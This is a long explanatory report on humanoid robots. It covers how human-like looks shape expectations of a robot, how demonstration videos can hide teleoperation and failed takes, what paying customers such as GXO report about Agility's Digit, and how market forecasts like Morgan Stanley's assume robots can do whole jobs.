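The results are stronger for robots that participants had compared to a person. The 805 participants also rated how literal each of these robots' likeness was, from 1 (very abstract) to 9 (very literal). Each additional point was associated with a rise of 0.26 in expected handling and movement, a trend that runs from about −1.2 for the most abstract robots to 0.8 for the most literal. Expected perception rose by only 0.10 per point. Among robots that already look somewhat like a person, a closer likeness may therefore raise expectations of physical skill more than expectations of perception.

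This trend does not prove that the likeness caused the expectation. The same people gave both ratings, so someone impressed by a robot might have rated it higher on both. Robots that look more human are also more likely to have arms, and people can reasonably expect a robot with arms to handle objects better.

Dennler and colleagues collected their robots in June 2020, before most of today's humanoids existed. Many were desktop companions about 25 cm tall, and another large group stood around 150 cm. A robot's size appeared to affect how competent it seemed in *Bot Appétit!* (2025), an exploratory study in which people arranged a virtual-reality kitchen around motionless robots. People might therefore expect more of an adult-sized humanoid than of the robots in Dennler's pictures, partly because of its size.

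### Whether a human look suggests skill or a mind

Robots can resemble people in different ways. Elizabeth Phillips and colleagues built the ABOT database (2018), which contains pictures of 251 real robots with scores from 0 to 100 for overall human likeness. It also has separate scores for four features: the body and limbs, surface details, the face, and mechanical means of moving. A robot with well-formed arms and a blank visor can score high on limbs and low on the face.

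Malle and colleagues cite research in which a torso, arms and fingers suggested to people that a robot could perceive, learn, act and communicate, while eyelashes, skin and clothing suggested that it had feelings and a sense of right and wrong. If this pattern holds for current models, a factory humanoid with jointed fingers and no face should lead people to expect it to be able to work more than to have emotions.

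Details that have nothing to do with a robot's physical ability can change which jobs people think suit it. BBC Science Focus' *It isn’t always the best idea to design robots* describes an experiment at Bielefeld University in Germany with two versions of a humanoid robot that differed only in hair length. People rated the long-haired version better suited to housework and care, and less suited to technical repairs. Since hair doesn't affect how well a robot makes repairs, the participants were applying stereotypes about women.

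In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) looked for signs that people attribute a mind to a robot. They divided 180 people in the UK into three groups and showed each group a picture of a different robot from ABOT. Toyota's one-armed Human Support Robot scores about 10 for human likeness, the small humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, which closely resembles a real woman, scores 97. Participants read that the robot had done ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each.

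Some explanations implied a mind, for instance that the robot "saw creases in the fabric", while others referred to programming or sensors. The share implying a mind was 64% for Toyota's robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Looking more human made some difference, but the correlation was weak (0.18, where 1 would be perfect). Kopecka and Such think people may have attributed a mind even to Toyota's robot because the survey described it as working by itself, so the description may well have mattered more than the picture.

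Kopecka and Such also asked participants for three words to describe the robot. Participants did not use words such as "intelligent", "autonomous" or "useful" significantly more often for the more human-looking robots. They used "useful" and similar words most often for Toyota's robot, 29 times compared with 20 for Nadine. This is weak evidence about expected physical skill, because participants had already read in the survey that the robot could do the chores. The researchers also calculated more than 30 correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two could appear significant by chance.

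Across these experiments, a human look raises expectations of perception and, to a lesser extent, of a mind and physical skill, but it doesn't reliably make a robot seem more competent overall. People may also not be fully aware of what they assume. Kopecka and Such cite an earlier experiment by Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in which participants who were asked directly about robots' mental abilities attributed them only to robots above a certain level of human likeness. People explaining chores, however, attributed such abilities freely to Toyota's robot.

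### Unease at near-human machines

Looking human raises people's expectations of a robot, but it may also make them uneasy. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost but not quite human. At that point people find them eerie, and warm to them again only if the likeness becomes nearly perfect. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley.

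Word choices in Kopecka and Such's survey fit part of this pattern. Participants chose "eerie" and similar words three times each for Toyota's robot and Nao, and 14 times for Nadine. But Nadine was the only very lifelike robot in the survey, so participants may have been reacting to something particular about it. The survey also included no robot more lifelike than Nadine, so it can't show whether the unease fades again.

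Dennler and colleagues found more discomfort with human-like robots than with the others, although average discomfort was still below neutral. The human-like robots that also appear in ABOT averaged only about 48 on its human-likeness score, roughly the same as Nao. Some discomfort may therefore begin well before a robot looks almost human, which Mori's curve does not predict.

People can find a robot eerie without thinking it incapable. Kopecka and Such's participants described Nadine as intelligent about as often as they did Toyota's robot. But they were less likely to expect a more human-looking robot to explain that its user had asked it to do something. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may be reluctant to talk to an eerie machine, or may be less inclined to see a lifelike robot as a tool that takes orders. In either case, a more human look could make a household robot harder to use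 without changing what people think it can do.

### How behaviour changes expectations

What a robot visibly does probably influences people's judgements more than how it looks. In Cha and colleagues' experiment, success or failure changed the robot's physical rating by 1.27 points out of 7. In Dennler's study, human-like and machine-like robots differed by only 0.36 points for handling and movement. These figures are only roughly comparable because the experiments asked different questions about different robots. People can also become attached to a machine with no human shape. According to the BBC Science Focus article, owners name their robot vacuums, and Star Wars fans love R2-D2, a roughly can-shaped robot on wheels.

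Human-like behaviour may make people judge a robot more harshly when it fails. In Cha and colleagues' videos, a robot that chatted scored 5.6 for physical ability when it fetched a meal and 3.9 when it dropped it. A robot that gave warnings scored 5.2 and 4.1. Participants found it odd that a robot could make conversation but not acknowledge its mistake. Some said the warnings had "revealed its limitations", so the accident surprised them less.

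This reversal is small, and Cha and colleagues report no significant interaction between speech and success. They also varied the robot's speech rather than its appearance. The result makes it plausible that a human appearance would also increase disappointment after a failure, but testing this would require comparing similar failures by robots of different shapes.

Malle and colleagues are as concerned about misplaced trust as about disappointment. They cite a study in which people were willing to unlock a university dormitory for a talking robot that appeared to be delivering food. They also write that people follow advice from humanoid robots more readily than advice from mechanical-looking ones, although a human shape is no evidence of better knowledge.

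Makers could try to correct these inferences by explaining what their robots can't do, but Malle and colleagues doubt that this would work well. People don't read manuals, and a robot's eyes, speech and self-propelled movement may influence them more than any written warning. It may help more if the robot says it can't do a task when asked. This resembles the movement warnings in Cha's experiment, though several participants found constant warnings tiresome.

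Experience should also correct first impressions. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoids, holds that people first form expectations from a robot's appearance, then adjust them towards what it repeatedly does. A warehouse worker who spends a month beside a humanoid will probably judge its abilities more accurately than someone who has seen only a picture or a short video. Most people, including many who decide whether to fund a robot, are still in the second group.

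### Hurst's backward knees

Hurst learned how much a human look can matter while building walking robots at Oregon State University. Quartz's *We just can't stop building robots that look like humans* reports that his early designs resembled birds, with knees that bent backwards like a flamingo's. Jessy Grizzle, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan who worked with him, asked him to reverse the knee to make the robot look more human.

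Strangers immediately became more interested in the robot. Students got excited and reporters wrote about it, so funders already knew of the work when Hurst applied for grants. Hurst thought the backward knee had worked better in practice, "but people didn't like it as much". He told Quartz that he would never again build a machine "from purely an engineering stance".

The story comes close to an experiment, because Hurst changed the robot's appearance and saw people react differently. But it is one engineer's recollection, with no count of visitors or grants. It is also about the attention the robot got, not what people expected it to do. Strangers may have liked the new legs, and reporters may have found the robot interesting, without thinking it was any more capable.

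Even for Hurst, looks did not always win. Agility kept backward-bending legs on its Digit robots until Digit 5.

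## From demonstration video to paid work

Most people with an opinion of humanoids have seen them only on video. A genuine video can still mislead viewers about what a robot does on an ordinary day, because the makers choose what to show. Paying customers also see the failures, so their accounts are better evidence, though there are far fewer accounts than videos.

### What a demonstration can hide

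Teleoperation is the hardest thing to spot in a demonstration video because it can look exactly like autonomy. The operator typically wears a headset showing the view from the robot's cameras and moves a pair of hand controllers, and the robot's arms copy the movements. Control can also be partial. A robot may walk under its own policy while a person controls its hands, or operate on its own until a person takes over for a difficult step.

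A robot that follows a script plays back stored movements and may not use its cameras. It looks skilful as long as every object is where it was when engineers recorded the script. A video is therefore more informative if somebody disturbs the scene.

A trained policy can cope with small changes, but its developers can still arrange the scene to suit it. They may have recorded hundreds of training examples with the shirt, table and lighting used in the demonstration. They can also speed up the video. At ten times normal speed, a robot that takes ten minutes to clear a table appears to take one. Some companies show the multiplier in a corner of the video, and running water or a person walking past can also reveal the speed-up.

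Robot makers often don't say whether the robots in their videos are acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from makers in October 2026 for a statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, included such a statement, and one from AgiBot had a partial label. Five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTech had no statement, and the site could not check the 1X video. The sample is small, a missing label does not mean that a person was steering, and a label is only the maker's own claim.

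### Counting the failed takes

A video also leaves out the attempts that went wrong. If a robot succeeds with probability p each time and the takes are independent, the chance of at least one good take in n is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of failing fifty times in a row, so its makers have about a 92% chance of getting at least one good take in fifty tries.

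| Success rate per attempt | 10 takes | 50 takes | 200 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A team can film fifty attempts at a two-minute task in a working day and release only a successful one. That video looks the same as one of a robot that succeeds every time.

Cutting between takes helps even more. Suppose a job has ten steps and the robot gets each one right half the time. On average, it would complete the whole job once in 1,024 unbroken attempts, but a crew that filmed each step separately and reset the scene between takes would need only 20 short takes. Holson's household contest ruled this out by requiring uncut film, but a robot that failed about half the time could still win.

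Selection also happens across companies. If each of China's roughly 150 humanoid makers tried a stunt once, with a 1% chance of success, there would be a 78% chance that at least one had a successful video to publish, and viewers would see none of the failures.

A successful take proves that the robot's body and controller can do the task at least once under the conditions in the video. That is important news if experts thought the task was impossible, but it is very little evidence of whether the next attempt will succeed.

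A robot that succeeds in every published trial may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a highest plausible failure rate of about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A robot that folds 20 shirts without a mistake could still fail on about 15% of shirts. It would have to fold about 300 in a row without a mistake to show, with the same confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time.

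Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an article on a small investment site, reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial in China. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.13%, or about one failure every 2.7 hours at that pace. That may be good enough for a factory, but ruling out a rate of one failure per eight-hour shift would take about three error-free shifts. The rule also assumes that later conditions match those of the trial and that the company did not pick its best day.

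### Tesla's bartenders and 1X's home robot

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, Optimus robots walked among the guests, served drinks and chatted. Bloomberg reported a few days later that people had controlled some of this remotely, although the robots walked by themselves. A guest who asked one of the robots about it was told that a human was assisting. Much of the bartending and conversation was therefore the operators' work, so clips of the event don't show that Optimus could run a bar by itself.

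Teleoperation has legitimate uses. Engineers rely on it for training data, and a company can sell it openly, as the Norwegian-American company 1X does with its home robot, Neo. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and reports that the first American homes are due to receive the robot at the end of 2026. At first Neo will not be fully autonomous, and operators will control it.

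When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it said that Neo could do a few simple things alone, such as opening a door or fetching an object. For a chore the robot did not know, the owner could book a session with an operator, and the recordings would help train it. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo at that time and saw it do nothing by itself. With an operator in control, Neo took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

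Neo's hands have improved since then. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes a new version with tendon-like cables, touch sensing and force control, but adds that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that by October 2026 Neo was on sale but still worked under an operator's control.

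A remotely operated robot still gets the dishes clean, but it lets a stranger see into the kitchen, which is why Mielnik raises concerns about privacy. It also adds the cost of the operator's time. If an operator costs $15 an hour, the whole $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 33 hours of control, roughly an hour a day, with nothing left over for the robot.

The cost falls quickly if the robot needs help only occasionally. One operator could look after ten robots that each need help 10% of the time, although about a quarter of the time two or more would need help at once, and all but one would have to wait. The share of time a robot spends under human control therefore matters a great deal to the business, but viewers can't judge it from a short video.

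These are the questions to ask of any demonstration:

- Did a person control any part of the robot, and for how much of the time?
- Had the robot practised with these objects in this room?
- Is the film uncut and at normal speed, and how long would a person take?
- How many attempts did the robot make, including those nobody published?
- What counted as a success, and who put things right after a failure?
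- Has a customer confirmed the result, or only the maker?

### What Digit does for its customers

Agility had to answer some of these questions when it went public, because US law required it to file its accounts and describe its contracts. By then it had more experience of paid work than any American rival.

Digit mostly moves plastic bins. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes its work at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Digit lifts bins from mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor, and Agility's software coordinates the handover. GXO began with a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024. GeekWire reports that customers also use Digit to load and unload machines.

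The machine with this record is among the less human-looking humanoids. Its hands, for example, are more like grippers or claws. Hurst told investors that "we've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person," according to *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026).

Agility reports 65,000 hours of work for its robots, equal to about 31 people working full time for a year. Agility had announced GXO's total of more than 100,000 totes by November 2025, about 17 months after the agreement. That averages about 270 totes per working day for the whole site, which a person moving one every 15 seconds would finish in a little over an hour. Digit may have been idle on many of those days, so the average doesn't measure its speed, but it does suggest that the robots did a small part of the warehouse's work.

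Agility reports that Digit is about 98% accurate at GXO "while on-task", which excludes any time the robot was stopped or waiting. Nexithon Technologies points out that nobody publishes totes per robot per hour, hours per robot, time lost to breakdowns or the share of tasks that need a person. A buyer would need all of these figures to work out whether Digit pays for itself.

Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, writes that Agility has deployed Digit at nine customer sites. Nexithon Technologies and 钛媒体's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*, a Chinese business article on the listing, call them nine "committed" facilities. A customer can commit a site before any robot works there, so nine may not be the number of sites where Digit is working. The customers' own accounts are often more modest than Agility's.

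| Customer | Agility's account | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| GXO | Three robots | Over 100,000 totes moved, but no return on investment yet |
| Schaeffler, car parts | Eight robots | Schaeffler counts three |
| Toyota Canada | Current user | Press reports in April 2026: seven contracted, three being installed |
| Mercado Libre, online retail | Current user | The company was "excited to test" |
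| Amazon | Several completed pilots | Testing began in 2023 |
| AGCO, farm machinery | Planned customer | Pilot due in 2027 |

Most of the table comes from Nexithon Technologies and GeekWire. Rojas (2026) describes the AGCO plan in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* and says the robots will start by sorting and stacking parts. GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota together have between nine and 18 Digits, depending on whose figures are right. Nexithon Technologies calls the GXO warehouse the only customer-confirmed deployment, but it also reports that Schaeffler has twice confirmed three robots, so customers have confirmed at least two deployments.

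Amazon's tests show that a robot can do a task and still not be adopted for regular work. 钛媒体 reports that two of Agility's Digit robots moved empty totes at a warehouse south of Seattle, in an area closed to staff. When Agility discussed using more of them, Amazon said one of its wheeled robots had needed three or four years of safety certification, and asked how a robot that has to balance would pass. Agility told GeekWire that it hopes to work with Amazon again once Digit 5 is out.

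GXO is the most useful source because it has tried many humanoids and reports to its own shareholders. In August 2026, its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said, "We have not achieved ROI [return on investment] on humanoids yet." FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO's fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M* reports that GXO had run 45 humanoid pilots by then and that Kelleher expected a return to be a couple of years away. GXO also planned to have around 20,000 robots of all kinds at work that year. According to 钛媒体 (TMTPost), GXO considered none of its humanoids to be in full production, although Agility describes the Georgia site as a commercial deployment.

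GXO is still expanding its trials, and announced in October that Digit would start work at two more warehouses (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). 钛媒体 thinks that GXO is paying to learn, and that the new sites will show whether robots can start work faster and with fewer engineers on hand. Paying to learn is reasonable for a company of GXO's size, but a repeat order placed for that reason is weaker evidence that the robots do useful work than one placed because the first robots paid for themselves.

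Kelleher wants better hands more than faster legs. In *GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026), he describes the ideal robot as strong enough to unload a truck and dexterous enough to sort lipstick. GXO's pilots include both wheeled and two-legged humanoids.

### Revenue and the $300 million order

Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, according to Crowe. Robot sales made up 87% of revenue. The remaining $213,349 came from services, which included training and software support as well as all subscription fees, so subscription income was lower than that. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the filing, Sankar (2026) calculates that the full $213,349 would pay for about 25 robot-months at Agility's current price, or about two robots working for a year.

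Nearly two-thirds of Agility's 2025 revenue came from related parties (investors and others with ties to the company). One investor bought five robots for about $210,000 each. In the first half of 2026, Agility sold no robots and its revenue fell to $174,362. It was preparing a new model at the time, so a pause in sales is not surprising, but these figures make large payments from independent customers unlikely.

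The order for Digit 5 is far bigger. Agility reports more than $300 million in committed orders, all from one unnamed customer that is also a related party. The customer is to rent 1,000 robots for three years, or about $100,000 per robot per year. The deal depends on Agility and the robot meeting agreed milestones and feature requirements. Sankar adds that the customer receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares, as the robots go into service, so Agility is giving up some of its own value to win the order. Agility had built about ten Digit 5 robots by November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies, and plans to put the model on general sale at the end of 2027.

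Agility collects the $100,000 fee every year but pays for a robot's materials only once, so a fair comparison has to cover the robot's whole working life. Black instead compares a single year's fee with the $125,000 cost of materials for the previous model, Digit 4, and sees a mismatch.

Sankar estimates that the materials for each Digit 5 will cost about $150,000 when it goes on sale. Installation costs Agility another $15,000, and servicing costs $15,000 a year. Agility's standard charge is $25,000 upfront and $8,500 a month. Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, it would collect $535,000 and spend $240,000, leaving $295,000 for research, administration and profit. If the robot lasted only three years, or the customer did not renew, $121,000 would be left.

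So the price can cover the cost of building a robot if the robot lasts and the customer keeps it. Sankar suspects that some earlier Digits did not last five years, because Agility wrote off $2.8 million in 2025, apparently on robots already in service. Agility expects the cost of materials to fall to $75,000 per robot once it builds 1,000 a year, and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. That would be a fifth of the starting cost, a steeper fall than would be possible if Brooks is right about materials.

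### When a robot costs less than a worker

A customer deciding whether to renew will compare the robot with a person. Suppose an employer pays $30 an hour for a worker, including taxes and benefits. A robot that rents for $100,000 a year breaks even when it has done $100,000 worth of that person's work:

hours needed = yearly fee ÷ (hourly labour cost × speed)

Speed here means the robot's output per hour as a share of a person's. At human speed, the robot must work about 3,300 hours a year, which is more than one and a half full-time jobs. At 60% of human speed, it must work about 5,600.

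| Speed compared with a person | Hours needed per year | Per day, working every day | Per day, working 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,333 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 80% | 4,167 | 11.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 5,556 | 15.2 | 22.2 |
| 50% | 6,667 | 18.3 | 26.7 |

The last row applies to humanoids in Chinese factories if UBTech's founder is right that they are half as efficient as people. At a site open only on weekdays, such a robot could never break even at this price, because it would have to work more than 24 hours a day. Agility says that Digit can work up to 20 hours a day, so a robot at 60% speed could pay for itself at a site that is busy day and night all week, but few warehouses have that much of one task.

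Human help raises the break-even point. If the robot handles 120 totes an hour, gets 2% of them wrong, and a worker needs two minutes to sort out each mistake, the help takes nearly five minutes an hour and costs $2.40. At 60% speed the robot does $18 worth of work an hour, so the help reduces its hourly value to $15.60 and raises the break-even point to about 6,400 hours. If Digit's 98% accuracy means something similar, correcting its errors would also be expensive.

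Sankar makes the same comparison with American warehouse wages and gets a labour cost of $24 to $28 an hour. Digit costs the same per hour as a person if it works at human speed for 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts. On a single shift, five days a week, it costs $49 an hour. Agility charges a fixed fee however little the customer uses the robot, so the customer's losses would affect Agility's income only when the contract comes up for renewal.

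Employing people costs more than their wages. Kelleher told Brady that a quarter of warehouse workers leave each year and that GXO can't find enough workers. A robot that costs somewhat more per hour may still be worth having if the alternative is an empty post, or if the job often injures people. But an ordinary machine might fill the same post. Fixed conveyors and arms are good at work like moving totes from one set of rollers to another, so a humanoid has to beat them as well as the worker.

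### Figure, Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Apptronik

In November 2026 Black said that Tesla's Optimus, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Apptronik's Apollo were still being prepared for market. None of the three companies has published accounts comparable to Agility's for its humanoid business, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own announcements.

Figure's best-documented job was at BMW's car plant in South Carolina, where its robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure said in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running, or about one part every 50 seconds. In spring 2025, after Adcock spoke of a fleet of robots at the plant, a BMW spokesman had told Fortune that only one was working at a time. Figure later retired those robots in favour of a newer model.

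Tesla intends to be the first large user of its own robot, Optimus. Musk told investors in January 2026 that the robot was still in research and development and was not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. His statement is more believable than most company statements because it went against Tesla's interest.

Boston Dynamics said the same month that all the Atlas robots it would deliver in 2026 were going to Hyundai, which owns the company, and to its research partner Google DeepMind. Hyundai plans to begin using Atlas at its car plant in Georgia in 2028, first to put parts in order for assembly. An owner has reasons to buy that an independent customer would not, so these deliveries are weak evidence of whether Atlas is worth its price.

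Apptronik has the most outside interest of the four. Besides its trial at Mercedes-Benz, it has a letter of intent from GXO for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), trials in working warehouses will begin in 2027 and cover picking, packing, sorting and moving cases, and Apollo must meet productivity and safety targets before the first deployment late that year. The letter of intent is only a plan, so GXO could still end up with no robots.

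According to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), Apollo has reached 96% of human efficiency in warehouse tests such as kitting, or gathering the parts for one order or product. At that efficiency in real work, it would need only about 3,500 hours a year to break even at Digit's price. The Mercedes-Benz trial also reported 96%, but that was a success rate, not a speed. Nexithon Technologies reports that Apptronik and GXO tried more than 50 tasks at Apptronik's own test site, which has no delivery deadlines. GXO's trials in 2027 should show how much of that efficiency Apollo maintains in a busy warehouse.

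### Who buys Chinese humanoids

Chinese companies ship nearly all the world's humanoids, so what the shipment figures mean depends largely on who buys from them. Unitree disclosed its customers when it listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. 钛媒体 reports that research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, and industrial uses 9%. The remaining 17% or so presumably came from consumers and commercial uses such as shows.

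Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 for 868 million yuan, an average of about 166,000 yuan (roughly $23,000) each, which many university laboratories can afford. A laboratory buys a humanoid to develop walking or manipulation for it, so it needs a sturdy body and open software rather than a robot that can already do a job. Sales to researchers may speed up progress, but they show demand for a body to experiment on, and a robot with very few skills can meet that demand.

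In entertainment, the human shape is part of what customers pay for. A dancing robot at a trade fair or shopping centre can earn its fee by running a script on a flat stage. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were actually working. Nexithon Technologies, which reports the estimate, adds that buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Zhou sells parts to the industry, so he has little reason to play down its success.

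After visiting suppliers in 2026, HSBC analyst Helen Fang estimated that factories made up about half of Chinese demand, government and private programmes 30%, and exhibitions and demonstrations 20%. Her estimate is a year more recent than Unitree's figures and covers all makers, including those such as UBTech that sell full-size robots to factories, which may explain why it gives industry a larger share. Demand may also have moved towards industry as the robots improved.

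A humanoid delivered to a car plant may be working a full shift, taking part in a trial or recording training data under a remote operator, so counting deliveries to factories doesn't show what work the robots do. If Fang's split applied to the roughly 38,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, about 19,000 would have gone to factories. Data on hours worked without help, and on repeat orders from customers with no stake in the maker, would show how many are doing a worker's job.

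## How the confusion enters forecasts and investment

Forecasters have almost no records of humanoids doing a worker's job unaided, so they usually start from a number they can look up, the wages that employers pay people. A typical market forecast then multiplies that number by three shares:

market = wage bill × share of tasks the robot can do × share of sites where it pays × share of buyers who adopt it

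Only tests of real robots can show what share of tasks a robot can do. A forecaster who has no such tests and pictures a machine shaped like a worker can easily assume a share close to 100%.

In the Morgan Stanley podcast *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy*, Jonas and Zhong (2025) put the world's wage bill at $40 trillion, or 4 billion workers at $10,000 each. If robots paid for themselves at half of all sites and a quarter of the buyers there adopted them, the first row of the table would come to $5 trillion. Nobody has measured either share, and these values were chosen only to produce that total.

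| Share of tasks the robot can do | Market |
|---|---|
| 100% | $5 trillion |
| 50% | $2.5 trillion |
| 20% | $1 trillion |
| 5% | $250 billion |

Cutting the task share from 100% to 5% shrinks the market twentyfold. The real fall would probably be larger, because the task share also affects how many sites would save money by using a robot. A robot that costs $100,000 a year has to replace about 3,300 hours of work a year at $30 an hour to break even. If it can do everything, a site with two full-time workers has enough work to cover its cost. If it can do only 5% of each person's job, the site needs about 34 workers. If that cut the share of suitable sites from 50% to 20%, the market would fall to $100 billion, a fiftieth of the first estimate.

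Brooks quotes Elon Musk's prediction that Optimus could generate $30 trillion in revenue. In *Almost Human*, Jonas (2024) estimated the world's total annual wages at about the same amount. If Musk meant yearly revenue, Tesla's robots would have to do all the world's paid work, including desk work, at full human wages and without competitors.

The confusion can also enter through a definition. In an article on a market study, Springer Professional describes humanoids as machines that look like people and can also perform universal tasks in human surroundings, then reports a forecast of a billion of them by 2050. Under that definition, every humanoid can do 100% of the tasks before anyone has tested one. Today's shipment counts include any machine of roughly the right shape, so a graph that joins those counts to such a forecast switches from counting machines by shape alone to counting only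 those that can also do the tasks.

Published forecasts differ about as much as the rows of the table. Diamandis (2024), in *MetaTrend Robotics*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $38 billion by 2035. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots why the convergence moment is now* forecasts $300 billion for the same year, or $750 billion in an optimistic case. The optimistic figure is about twenty times Goldman's, though the two firms may disagree about prices and adoption as well as tasks.

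### Morgan Stanley's billion humanoids

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025), the best-known forecast, predicts about a billion humanoids by 2050 and a market of more than $5 trillion. *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025) gives a more exact figure of $4.7 trillion a year, or about $4,700 for each robot in use. Morgan Stanley expects a humanoid to cost $50,000 in rich countries by 2050 and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones. At those prices, the revenue figure implies that owners replace each robot every three to eleven years. That is reasonable, so the forecast depends mainly on whether there will be a billion robots.

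The bank's price forecast is cautious. It expects the price of a robot in rich countries to fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to $50,000 in 2050. That is a factor of four, and Brooks thinks prices might fall by that much at most. Brooks and the bank disagree much more about what the robots will be able to do.

Morgan Stanley's *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?* (2024) rates 831 types of US job by how suitable each is for a humanoid. It concludes that 63 million humanoids could affect 40% of employees and about $3 trillion in pay by 2050. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 40% is about 64 million, or almost exactly one worker per robot. The pay comes to roughly $48,000 per robot, close to one worker's wages. The analysts therefore appear to assume that one humanoid takes over one whole job.

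This estimate could be right about the amount of work, since a robot half as fast as a person could work two shifts. Its claim about the variety of work is much bolder, because the affected jobs include 70% of those in construction, where the site changes from day to day. Jonas also argues that robots will learn by watching people and that their design therefore "needs to be anthropomorphic". But two-armed robots with simple grippers have since learned from human video too.

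By 2025 Morgan Stanley had raised its US forecast to 77.7 million humanoids, but it expected less of them. It predicted that about 930 million of the world's billion humanoids would do "repetitive, simple, and structured work", and that only 80 million would be in homes. Most of the forecast therefore doesn't require general-purpose ability, but it does depend on humanoids competing with purpose-built machines at the work those machines do best. Factories worldwide had fewer than five million industrial robots in 2024, six decades after the first ones were sold. If other machines take most of this work, the humanoid forecast could be far too high even if Morgan Stanley is right about how much work will be automated.

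Morgan Stanley's forecast of 13 million humanoids in use by 2035 can be checked sooner. Counterpoint's figures add up to about 54,000 shipped between January 2025 and September 2026. To reach 13 million, the number in use would have to grow by about 80% a year, which is slower than shipments are growing now. It would then have to grow by about a third every year for 15 years, until 2050. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew slightly faster than that, at 38% a year, but for only eight years, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls that growth very high for any complex technology.

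Jonas told listeners that "false precision" could be dangerous in scenarios like these, but the bank estimates that China will have 302.3 million humanoids in 2050.

### Predictions and results

Musk has made more dated predictions about humanoids than anyone else in the industry. Morris (2024) reports his April and July 2024 promises, and Electrek's *Elon Musk shuts down ‘4D chess’ theory on Tesla Optimus production* covers several later ones. The table lists them alongside predictions by Jensen Huang and two sceptics.

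| Who and when | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2022 | People can probably buy an Optimus in three to five years | Not on sale; the period ends in 2027 |
| Musk, April 2024 | Optimus at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025, high production for others "hopefully" in 2026 | Missed |
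| Musk, early 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, around 1,000 of them doing productive work | Missed; several hundred deployed, for learning |
| Tesla, 2026 | 50,000 to 100,000 built in 2026 | Production has started, but Tesla gives no total |
| Huang, January 2026 | Human-level ability in 2026 | Not reached |
| Musk, October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |
| Brooks, March 2025 | Robot hands in practical use still "pathetic" beside human ones beyond 2036 | Open |
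| Hurst, October 2026 | Ten years until robots do useful work in homes | Open |

Between April 2024 and October 2026, the promised date for deliveries to other companies moved from 2025 to the end of 2027, a delay of at least two years. Customers are therefore about as far from getting a robot as when Musk first named a date. The production target has also slipped. *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025) reported that Musk hoped to start large-scale production by the end of 2026. *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes) reports that he now gives the last quarter of 2027.

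易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that Tesla's Fremont factory has built the first robots to meet the company's standard for mass production, though Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for them. Musk has become more cautious. When a fan suggested that Tesla was secretly ahead of schedule, he replied that production would be "extremely slow at first". Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk told investors the AI and the hands needed more work, as did the robot's durability, because Tesla had to make sure it did not wear out after a month of use.

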